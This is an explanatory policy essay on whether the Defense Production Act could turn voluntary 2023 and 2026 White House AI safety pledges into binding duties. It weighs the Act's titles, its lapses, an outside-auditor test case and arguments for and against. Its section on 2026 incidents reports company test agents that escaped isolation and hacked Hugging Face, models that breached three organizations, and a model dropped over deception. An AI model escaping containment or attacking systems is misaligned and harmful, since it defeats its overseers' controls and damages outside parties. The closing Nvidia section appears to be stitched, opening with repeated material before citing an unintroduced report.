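# Can the Defense Production Act make voluntary AI safety commitments enforceable?

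## What AI companies have promised and what the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a US statute that lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense. Presidents have used it for missiles, vaccines and baby formula, and it now figures in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, have twice signed safety pledges at the White House, in 2023 and in September 2026. No court or agency can enforce either pledge. Could a president use the Act, or some other emergency power, to make such pledges legally binding without waiting for Congress, and would that be wise?

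A promise is enforceable, as the term is used here, when law or contract creates a duty to keep it, someone is entitled to check whether the company complies, and a breach can lead to a penalty or court order. All three are necessary. If nobody may check, a company can ignore its duty without being found out, and if no penalty or court order can follow, the checker can only report the breach.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can let a deal proceed on the basis of binding promises known as mitigation agreements. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS at the Treasury Department, applied that standard to the 2026 AI safety pledge in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But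 There Is a Path Forward* (2026) and found that the pledge fell well short.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2026

The first set of commitments came out of talks with the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in 2024. They made eight promises. They would have internal and external testers examine their models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss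 of privacy, and build AI to help with problems like climate change and cancer. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covering much the same subjects came into force.

The 2026 accord is a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, along with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir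 among those who attended but did not sign. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir have therefore agreed only to the 2023 text, xAI only to the 2026 text, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI to both.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026) and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduce most of the accord's wording. The signers say they believe every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that this starts with robust internal processes at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. It is a little unclear which companies that covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that few companies train such models and a great many deploy them, while only six have signed.

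Then comes the operative sentence, in which the signers "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that track a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, above all around cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents of that kind before the meeting.
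2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes what does not.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and sees to it that the company deals with the problems they find.

This seems fine as a description of decent corporate practice, but Martin wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. Nobody can show that a company has breached its own opinion about what it ought to do. He found one firm "will", near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". (A second "will" seems to appear, but only in a prediction that the four layers will give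 the public confidence.) The promise to meet is therefore the clearest in the accord. It is also the most likely to get the signers sued, since competitors who meet to set common standards risk antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

The signers close the accord by writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that whether or not that happens, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This last line is firmer than "believe" and "should", and it should probably count as a promise to put the four layers in place. The promise is loose, because it sets no date and no standard for what counts as a robust control or an independent auditor. Some press coverage described the commitment in stricter terms. Republic World reported that the document "mandates"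 the layers and that companies "must" carry them out, but the sentences it quotes do not support this.

Of the two texts, the 2023 commitments do somewhat better on the duty part of the three-part test, because they are more detailed and a few of them, such as publishing a report, are concrete enough that an outsider could tell whether a company had complied. But neither text creates a legal obligation. Martin notes that the accord lacks the force of a statute or an executive order. Companies that mislead their customers about safety may be liable under ordinary consumer-protection law, but that liability would exist without any White House pledge.

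The 2023 text gives nobody a right to inspect anything. The accord provides for an auditor and a board committee, but both answer to the company, since the auditor is its own partner and the committee belongs to its own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) adds that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Five days after the signing, the administration created the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other senior officials. Crowell & Moring say its job is to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, and they mention no role in monitoring the accord. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would work.

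Neither text includes a penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of its "tremendous self-policing aspect". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, put the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The missing penalty matters more than it might in an industry under less financial pressure. Martin argues that safety work competes with capability work for the same money, staff and computing power, so a company will move resources toward safety only if the next dollar earns as much there, or if safety failures cost more than slowing down would. He cites the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock offering, which reports a 2025 operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position may sincerely want to be careful and still put its money into capability work instead. The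 argument may have limits, since a company might also fear a disaster or its insurers, but it explains why a pledge without a penalty might not change much.

### What remains of the 1950 Act

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. In 1953 it renewed three of the law's seven titles (I, III and VII) and let the other four expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The expired titles had given the government power to requisition property (Title II), set ceilings on prices and wages (Title IV), settle labor disputes (Title V) and control consumer and real-estate loans (Title VI). So the Act no longer expressly allows the government to seize a company's property, such as a steel mill or a model's weights. The remaining titles let the government put its orders first and spend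 money, and they contain various other provisions.

People who talk about "invoking" the Act usually mean Title I. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept a government contract or order, known as a rated order, and fill it before its other business. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully refusing to do what Title I requires is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

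The general condition for using Title I of the Defense Production Act is loose: the president must deem the step "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A stricter condition requires the president to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Section 101(b) ties those findings to control over the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a report from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, treats them as a condition on all of Title I. On that wider reading, a president who wanted to use Title I on an AI company would first have to explain what is scarce.

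Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for industries that national defense needs and that private investors will not build up fast enough. On 20 April 2026, Trump signed five determinations opening this support to coal, the power grid, petroleum, natural gas and large energy projects. In each, he waived the usual preconditions, including notice to Congress and a waiting period (Mondaq, *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*, 2026). Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Companies can decline this support, so a safety condition in a Title III contract would bind only those that accept the contract.

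Title VII, "General Provisions", sounds like the dull part, but for AI it may be the most important. Three of its sections matter here:

- Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including for an industrial base assessment, which is a study of whether an industry could serve national defense. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 drew on this power.
- Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives those who take part a defense against antitrust claims. Trump delegated this authority to the Defense Secretary in June 2026 to tackle bottlenecks in munitions production. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary in charge, talked about getting the "collective wisdom of all the assembled companies", according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (2026). For AI companies that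 have just promised to meet regularly and set standards, the attraction is obvious.
- Section 721 is the legal basis for CFIUS and its mitigation agreements. The Congressional Research Service regards CFIUS as separate and distinct from the rest of the Act, and in practice it is, but it sits in the same statute.

All of this depends on the definition of "national defense", which has broadened. The definition in Section 702 now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. "Critical infrastructure" means systems and assets, physical or cyber-based, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health. The Act's uses have grown too. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, counts hundreds of them,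 some directly related to defense "and some less so". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under which administrations of both parties subsidize industries they favor.

That growth makes it fairly easy to argue that AI bears on national defense. A model that can break into a power company's network is plausibly a subject for critical-infrastructure protection, even if nobody classifies it as a weapon. It is harder to show that a particular section of the Act permits a particular order.

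Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates most of the president's Defense Production Act powers to agency heads by subject: food to Agriculture, energy to Energy, health resources to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation, water to Defense, and everything else, including AI, to Commerce. A frontier developer that received a rated order would therefore most likely deal with the Commerce Department, or with the Pentagon acting under Commerce's rules. The president keeps some decisions, including the determination required before purchases and subsidies under section 303.

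### Whether the Act is in force in December 2026

The Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress has let it lapse twice in the last forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025.

Congress has recently extended the Act for only short periods. It did not renew the Act before it expired on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Public Law 119-37 revived it in November 2025, until 30 January 2026. In December the annual defense authorization law extended it to 30 September 2026. Material from the summer of 2026 gives that last date as the current one, but it is now out of date.

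The Act was probably extended to 11 December 2026 by H.R. 6500, a stopgap that Trump signed on 2 September to fund the government through the same date and extend various expiring programs. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions transportation and veterans' programs but not the Act. However, Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a text of 2 August, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the Act's expiry clause, and the Congressional Record shows that the Senate's version of H.R. 6500 came before the House with a Division B of the same name. The extension could have been dropped before the final vote, but that would be strange, and the administration kept using the Act afterwards. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers an October plan to spend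 the Act's funds on raising gasoline and diesel output.

In early December 2026 the Act is almost certainly in force, with only days left to run. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing another stopgap, into late March, but had not settled it when the article appeared. The last two stopgaps both extended the Act, so another short extension seems the most likely outcome, though this is a guess.

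Congress is also considering a longer renewal. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also narrow Title I. In addition to meeting the existing conditions, the president could use the priority power only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared. A president who wanted to give orders to AI companies would have to declare an emergency first, and defend the declaration.

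If Congress let the Act expire on 11 December, part of it would remain in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four provisions that never expire: sections 104, 707, 708 and 721. Section 104 bars the president from imposing wage and price controls without fresh authority from Congress, and section 707 protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with orders under the Act. Section 708 covers the voluntary agreements described above, and section 721 covers the CFIUS review. The president would lose rated orders and Title III funding, but could still bring AI companies together to negotiate voluntary agreements. Section 705, the information power, is not on the list, so whether any of it would survive depends on its wording.

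### The outside auditor as a test case

Whether the Act could enforce the whole accord is too vague a question to answer, because the accord combines beliefs, aspirations and a plan to hold meetings. One promise, in the third layer, is specific enough to analyze. Each company is to partner with an outsider who will make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

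This promise is a useful test partly because it is easy to observe, since a company either has such an auditor or does not. It also continues an idea from 2023, when companies promised outside testing. Of the four layers, it is the only one that involves someone who neither works for the company nor sits on its board, so it is where voluntary compliance is most likely to break down if the auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

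The promise is far from enforceable as it stands. Its terms would have to specify the date by which a company must have an auditor, what makes the auditor independent, which models and records the auditor may see, and what standard to apply. An official would need the right to read the findings, or at least to learn that an audit had taken place. There would also have to be consequences for a company that hired no auditor or ignored a good auditor's report.

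The Act's powers apply to different parts of that list, and none obviously fits all of it. The government could demand an existing audit report, but it is less clear that it could use a demand for information to make a company commission one. Violating a rated order carries a penalty, but rated orders are for purchases, and an audit of a company's own product would be an odd thing for the government to buy. Competitors that chose to join a voluntary agreement could set a common audit standard without fearing an antitrust suit. A CFIUS mitigation agreement could explicitly require an auditor, but only where there is a foreign investment to review.

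## The case for using emergency powers to bind AI developers

Some of the people behind the 2023 commitments did not expect them to be sufficient. Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor and one of their authors, told Sanger (2026) that the Biden team recognized at the time that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that Biden issued his executive order of October 2023 for this reason. He thinks it is even clearer now that the federal government has to act, though in those remarks he does not say which power it should use. (Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI firms, so he is hardly an enemy of the industry.)

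Biden's order is the closest anyone has come to doing what this position recommends. It used the Act to make companies tell the government about their safety tests, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported at the end of January 2024 that they were about to start. This duty did not require a company to pass a test or to hold back a model that failed one, so Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) overstates the order's effect when it describes it as codifying the July commitments. The administration was also looking to Congress for legislation at the time.

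Others who want to use the Act on AI mostly want something narrower or different. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker (2021) wrote that the Act "has broad scope and applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI". Baker thought the government could use section 705 to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs, and that the section might matter as much for AI as Title I. Baker also thought the government should probably save the allocation power for an emergency, such as a war or another country's decisive lead in AI. Baker was writing two years before the first pledges and was mainly concerned with supplies of chips, data and talent, so the paper supports using the Act on AI developers more than it supports using it for safety.

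In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) named the Defense Production Act among the existing powers that looked "particularly promising" for tracking and licensing frontier models. They also thought that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

The think tank Institute for Progress (2025) wanted to use the Act as an incentive. It asked the government to make heavy spending on security "a sensible commercial decision" for AI firms, and part of its plan was to use Title I to prioritize contracts for gas turbines and similar equipment. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security on 30 November, argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private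 business decision". That claim applies most directly to the 2023 promise to protect model weights from theft, and less directly to the 2026 accord's outside auditor.

Nobody seems to have proposed turning the whole 2026 accord into orders under the Act. The full argument therefore has to combine these separate claims, and several of the people who made them might well reject its conclusion.

### The argument for acting now

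Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers that compete with one another will not keep expensive safety promises for long unless someone can hold them to it.
2. Congress will not pass binding rules before much more dangerous models arrive.
3. The president already has the Act, which covers critical infrastructure and reaches every developer under US law, including those that signed nothing.
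4. A duty that falls on all developers at once does not leave the careful ones behind.
5. **So:** the president should use the Act now, and Congress can replace the orders with a statute when it is ready.

The claim about competition rests largely on Connor Martin's point that safety work has to compete with capability work for the same money. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and expects it to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) gives the usual reply from advocates of light-touch regulation, that companies already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe or a Chinese victory. Those reasons are real, but a company would bear the full loss from delaying a product to prevent a catastrophe and only part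 of the harm if it caused one.

There is fairly good evidence that Congress is slow. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. In *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Lieu), Representative Lieu complained that none of the several bills lawmakers had introduced had yet led to real accountability, while California, New York and Illinois had passed laws. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, for a 30-day review that could run for another 30 days. Its sponsors introduced it on 10 November, and according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it went to two House committees.

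Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, labs understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that have to defend against misuse can prepare. A president can act faster than Congress. The first reports under the Act came about six months after the first pledges in July 2023. But a later president can also undo an order quickly, as Trump did with Biden's after taking office. The pledges that Biden's order was supposed to strengthen outlasted it because nobody withdrew them.

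Binding AI developers under the Act also requires a president who wants to do so. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Trump to move beyond voluntary oversight led by the developers (ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026)). His order of 2 June instead set up a voluntary testing framework. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it would not stop Trump from issuing a different order under the Act, but it does suggest that he doesn't want to.

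The argument that the Act reaches AI developers is strong. The Act applies to "persons", which Baker notes includes individuals, corporations, partnerships and any other organized group. It would therefore cover xAI and Microsoft, which each signed only one of the two pledges, as well as start-ups that were not invited to the White House. The Lawfare analysis shortlisted three laws under which a president might require vetting of new models and quickly dismissed two, leaving the Act. However, as another Lawfare piece points out, even if the Act covers AI, not every demand under it is lawful. It is harder to establish what each section allows the government to demand.

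The remaining part of the argument, the common duty, is probably the most attractive. Suppose two developers each have a model ready, and each would spend three months on outside testing if the other did the same. If neither trusts the other to wait, both release early. A rule that makes both wait gives each company what it wanted. Fist and colleagues, who also write for the Institute for Progress, include a version of this idea in their criteria for good policy, which should "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries". But they are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they worry about creating a regulatory system that someone could misuse.

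Companies in other industries are already subject to common duties. Sanger points out that drug companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing may not certify its own planes, while AI companies need more government approvals for a data center than for the models they build with it. However, drug and aircraft approvals rest on ordinary statutes, so the comparison supports binding rules but gives no reason to prefer emergency powers.

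The common duty could be weaker in practice for two reasons. First, Title I's $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Prison might worry executives more, and Baker notes that federal courts can issue injunctions under the Act, which are probably a more useful threat. Second, an American order would not bind developers in China. It would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful only among companies that US law can reach, and a developer that mainly fears a Chinese competitor would still feel that it was losing time.

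### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

If pledges fail without enforcement, the record of the 2023 commitments should show it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signers on each. They accepted only evidence that a company had itself made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on about 76% of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as "protecting children".

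The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, did worst with 13%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this area, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. If the company scores are correct, the lower figure must be right, because three companies scored 66.7% and the other two at most 33.3%, which puts the average for all 16 at just under 17% at most. The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The high average for marking AI-generated content (92%) is misleading, since companies that make no audio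 or image models passed automatically.

The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may have kept its promise without publicizing it. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments did not require companies to show what they had done, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. But the scoring was lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

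So the study is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies kept their promises, weaker evidence that companies broke them, and weaker still that competition was the reason. The companies competing hardest scored best, whereas one might expect them to score worst if competition were weakening the promises. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. This may be because they had more staff to write reports, or because some of the promises were easy to keep. For instance, every company reported on its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing.

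Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with a public report on what it did to keep them. They do not conclude that the government should compel the companies, and they note that there is little evidence yet on whether mandatory AI rules work better than voluntary ones. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is more critical of voluntary commitments. He compared six ways of governing AI and described the labs' own commitments as having the weakest institutional design, although they are the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgment.

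### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic provided better evidence about competition in February 2026. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost exactly what the argument predicts, since a company that takes safety seriously looked at its rivals and decided that it could not stop alone. It made the change openly and broke no promise, because a company can always rewrite its own voluntary pledge. A government order would have removed that option, and if the order also covered competitors, Anthropic would have had less reason to want to weaken its commitment.

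Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The evaluation group METR, in an investigation published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July. Sanger concludes that the companies' early-warning systems "have clearly failed", by their own accounting, and that the companies discovered virtually all of these cases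 after the fact.

These incidents are alarming, but they do not obviously support the claim about competition. OpenAI failed to contain the agents while running a safety test of a kind that the 2023 commitments ask for; it had not skipped a test to save money. A legal duty to test would not have prevented this failure, though a duty to let an outsider check the containment might have, if the outsider had known what to look for. The incidents therefore make a better case for independent inspection than for simply turning the existing promises into law.

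One objection is that companies also stopped work in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI abandoned a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of the decision, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

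This counts against the strong version of the claim, that competition always wins. OpenAI made a substantial sacrifice by giving up time and a product while its rivals carried on, and it would be unfair to treat that as a publicity exercise. But the companies stopped because they had already found something badly wrong, in some cases after the public had heard about it too. That is weak evidence of how they would handle a less visible problem, or one they would have to spend money to find. They also chose what to pause and when to start again. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) likewise objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

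OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the study of the 2023 commitments, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a less careful developer would do. A legal duty would make the most difference to a developer that would not have paused without one.

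## The case against using emergency powers for AI oversight

Even someone who wants AI safety pledges enforced can object to a president enforcing them under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Opponents give four main reasons. First, the Act is meant to raise production, which safety rules restrain. Second, its terms are vague enough for a president to reward friends and punish critics. Third, the next president can cancel an order or turn it to the opposite purpose. Fourth, companies under compulsion may stop volunteering the information that safety work depends on.

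The people who make these arguments want different things. The Cato Institute mostly objects to unchecked executive power. In a Cato commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step". Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, would also accept a light-touch statute. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, asks Congress to narrow the Act itself. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, would let the president use the Act on AI as long as each order served a concrete defense need. She is more suspicious of new legislation than Cato is, because she expects Congress to give broad powers to agencies that the biggest AI firms would then capture.

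Unlike other critics, the Trump administration objects to binding AI rules rather than to the Act itself, which it has used for munitions, coal and fuel. It prefers self-policing and has been nervous even about voluntary rules. On 21 May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order that would have given trusted agencies and infrastructure defenders up to 90 days' early access to new models on a voluntary basis. The White House pulled it hours before the signing, reportedly because of objections that it could hinder American leadership in AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). The administration's position therefore gives little support to anyone whose main worry is presidential power.

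### A production law and a safety rule

Rated orders and Title III funding should both give the country more of something it needs for defense. A rule that holds back a model until an outsider has tested it does the opposite, at least in the short run.

Mehra cites the Act's declaration of policy, which tells agencies to "ensure the adequacy of productive capacity and supply", and points out that AI is not in short supply. She also thinks Biden's reporting duties worked against their purpose, because if the danger is that China will overtake the United States, paperwork that slows American developers increases it. The Civitas Institute argues that Congress did not have the vetting of unreleased models in mind when it passed the Act. Opponents could add that Congress let the Act's original powers to restrain business, such as price ceilings, expire.

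NTU went further and doubted that AI had much to do with national defense. Soon after Biden's order, it noted that a $5 million prize for a model as good as a Math Olympiad gold medalist was still unclaimed, and said that was a long way from weapons of mass destruction. This part of the argument is much weaker now. The Cato Institute, which tends to oppose regulation, wrote in October 2026 that the first models capable of advanced cyberattacks had appeared that year.

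The better version of the objection is that presidents have already stretched the Act too far, even though AI matters to defense. In April 2020, Trump designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open during the pandemic. In May 2022, after contamination closed the country's largest baby-formula plant, Biden ordered suppliers of key ingredients to serve formula makers before other customers. Mehra thinks both uses exceeded the law, since people could buy other food or other brands, and neither shortage threatened national defense. She accepts the pandemic orders for ventilators and vaccines, which had no substitute. The latest case came on 23 October 2026, when diesel cost about $6.30 a gallon. Trump signed a memorandum that declared domestic petroleum capacity essential to national defense and told the Defense Secretary to support it with purchases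 and finance, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Сможет ли Трамп одолеть дизельный кризис благодаря закону о военном производстве*, 2026).

However, Congress did much of the widening itself. In 1950 "national defense" meant military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure protection after the September 2001 attacks. Biden's support for solar panels and heat pumps drew complaints that he was bending the law, but Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, answers that the law itself makes renewable energy a national defense priority. An essay in American Affairs goes further, arguing that critics who ask what infant formula has to do with security misunderstand the Act's origins.

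The Act has also helped in some situations that seem far removed from war. Tucker (2024), in testimony to the House, credited the infant formula order with helping parents across the country feed their children. This suggests that the Act can do good outside war, although it doesn't show that the order was lawful, and Mehra would reply that better regulation of the formula market could have prevented the shortage.

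The critical-infrastructure clause seems to be the best answer to the purpose objection, because protecting a power grid doesn't require producing more of them. A duty to stop models from breaking into a grid fits that clause more naturally than a duty to ship baby formula does. The stated aim of the duties in Biden's order was closer to the older purpose: "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". NTU thought this stretched the imagination. It is less of a stretch if the armed forces depend on the models, since they would have little use for an AI system they could not trust.

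Mehra would still allow a fair range of AI orders under the Act, provided they had a concrete connection to defense capabilities, addressed a specific and identifiable threat, and used measures tied to tangible defense needs. For example, she would allow an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. That is fairly close to the first layer of the 2026 accord. Under her test, a president might be able to require an outside audit of whether a company's controls against hacking work, but probably not an audit of its models for bias.

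### Vague powers and political favoritism

Cato objects to what a president could do with this latitude. In its October essay, it argues that the government's present dealings with AI companies include no threshold for deciding when a company has broken its side of a bargain, no requirement that officials publish their reasons, and no way for a company to appeal. A president could therefore call a model dangerous when the real offense was that its answers were "too woke", or that its maker had annoyed him. Cato adds that much of what people do with AI is expression that the First Amendment protects.

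There is some precedent for this. Cato notes that the administration had already imposed export controls on one frontier developer "with little to no justification". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and, according to Cato, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato calls this jawboning, meaning official pressure on a company to do "voluntarily" what the government has not ordered by law.

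Earlier uses of the Act worried members of Congress for similar reasons. NTU quotes Phil Gramm, a former chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after President Clinton used it in California's energy crisis. NTU says that use arguably bankrupted natural gas suppliers.

Most of Cato's list describes informal pressure, though, and a formal order could supply much of what is missing. It could state which models it covers and what a company must do by when, set out the evidence behind it, and give the company a way to contest a finding. Biden's order did set technical thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, but Mehra calls them artificial. The opponents' objections conflict here, because a numerical threshold has to be a little arbitrary to limit an official's discretion.

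A president can change a threshold set by order, and one who wanted to punish a particular company could lower it until it covered that company's models. NTU therefore wants the limits written into the Act itself. It suggests a narrower list of permitted uses and timely approval by Congress for new interpretations. Under its proposal, the president could continue to order core defense uses alone, but newer uses would expire unless Congress acted.

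### The Nvidia report of November 2026

Critics argue that the Defense Production Act gives the president too much discretion to be a safe tool for AI oversight. The Act lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts deemed "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and it defines national defense broadly. Presidents have used it well beyond military supply. In 2022 the Biden administration invoked it to increase infant formula production, and in 2023 it relied on the Act to require developers of powerful AI models to report safety test results. Critics worry that an administration could use the same discretion to pressure AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

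The Post attributed this to three unnamed people. The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one of the three, an administration official, said the government could use it to "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, explains that this would have cut into the company's profits. An unnamed Pentagon official told her that the discussions "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael had made such a proposal.

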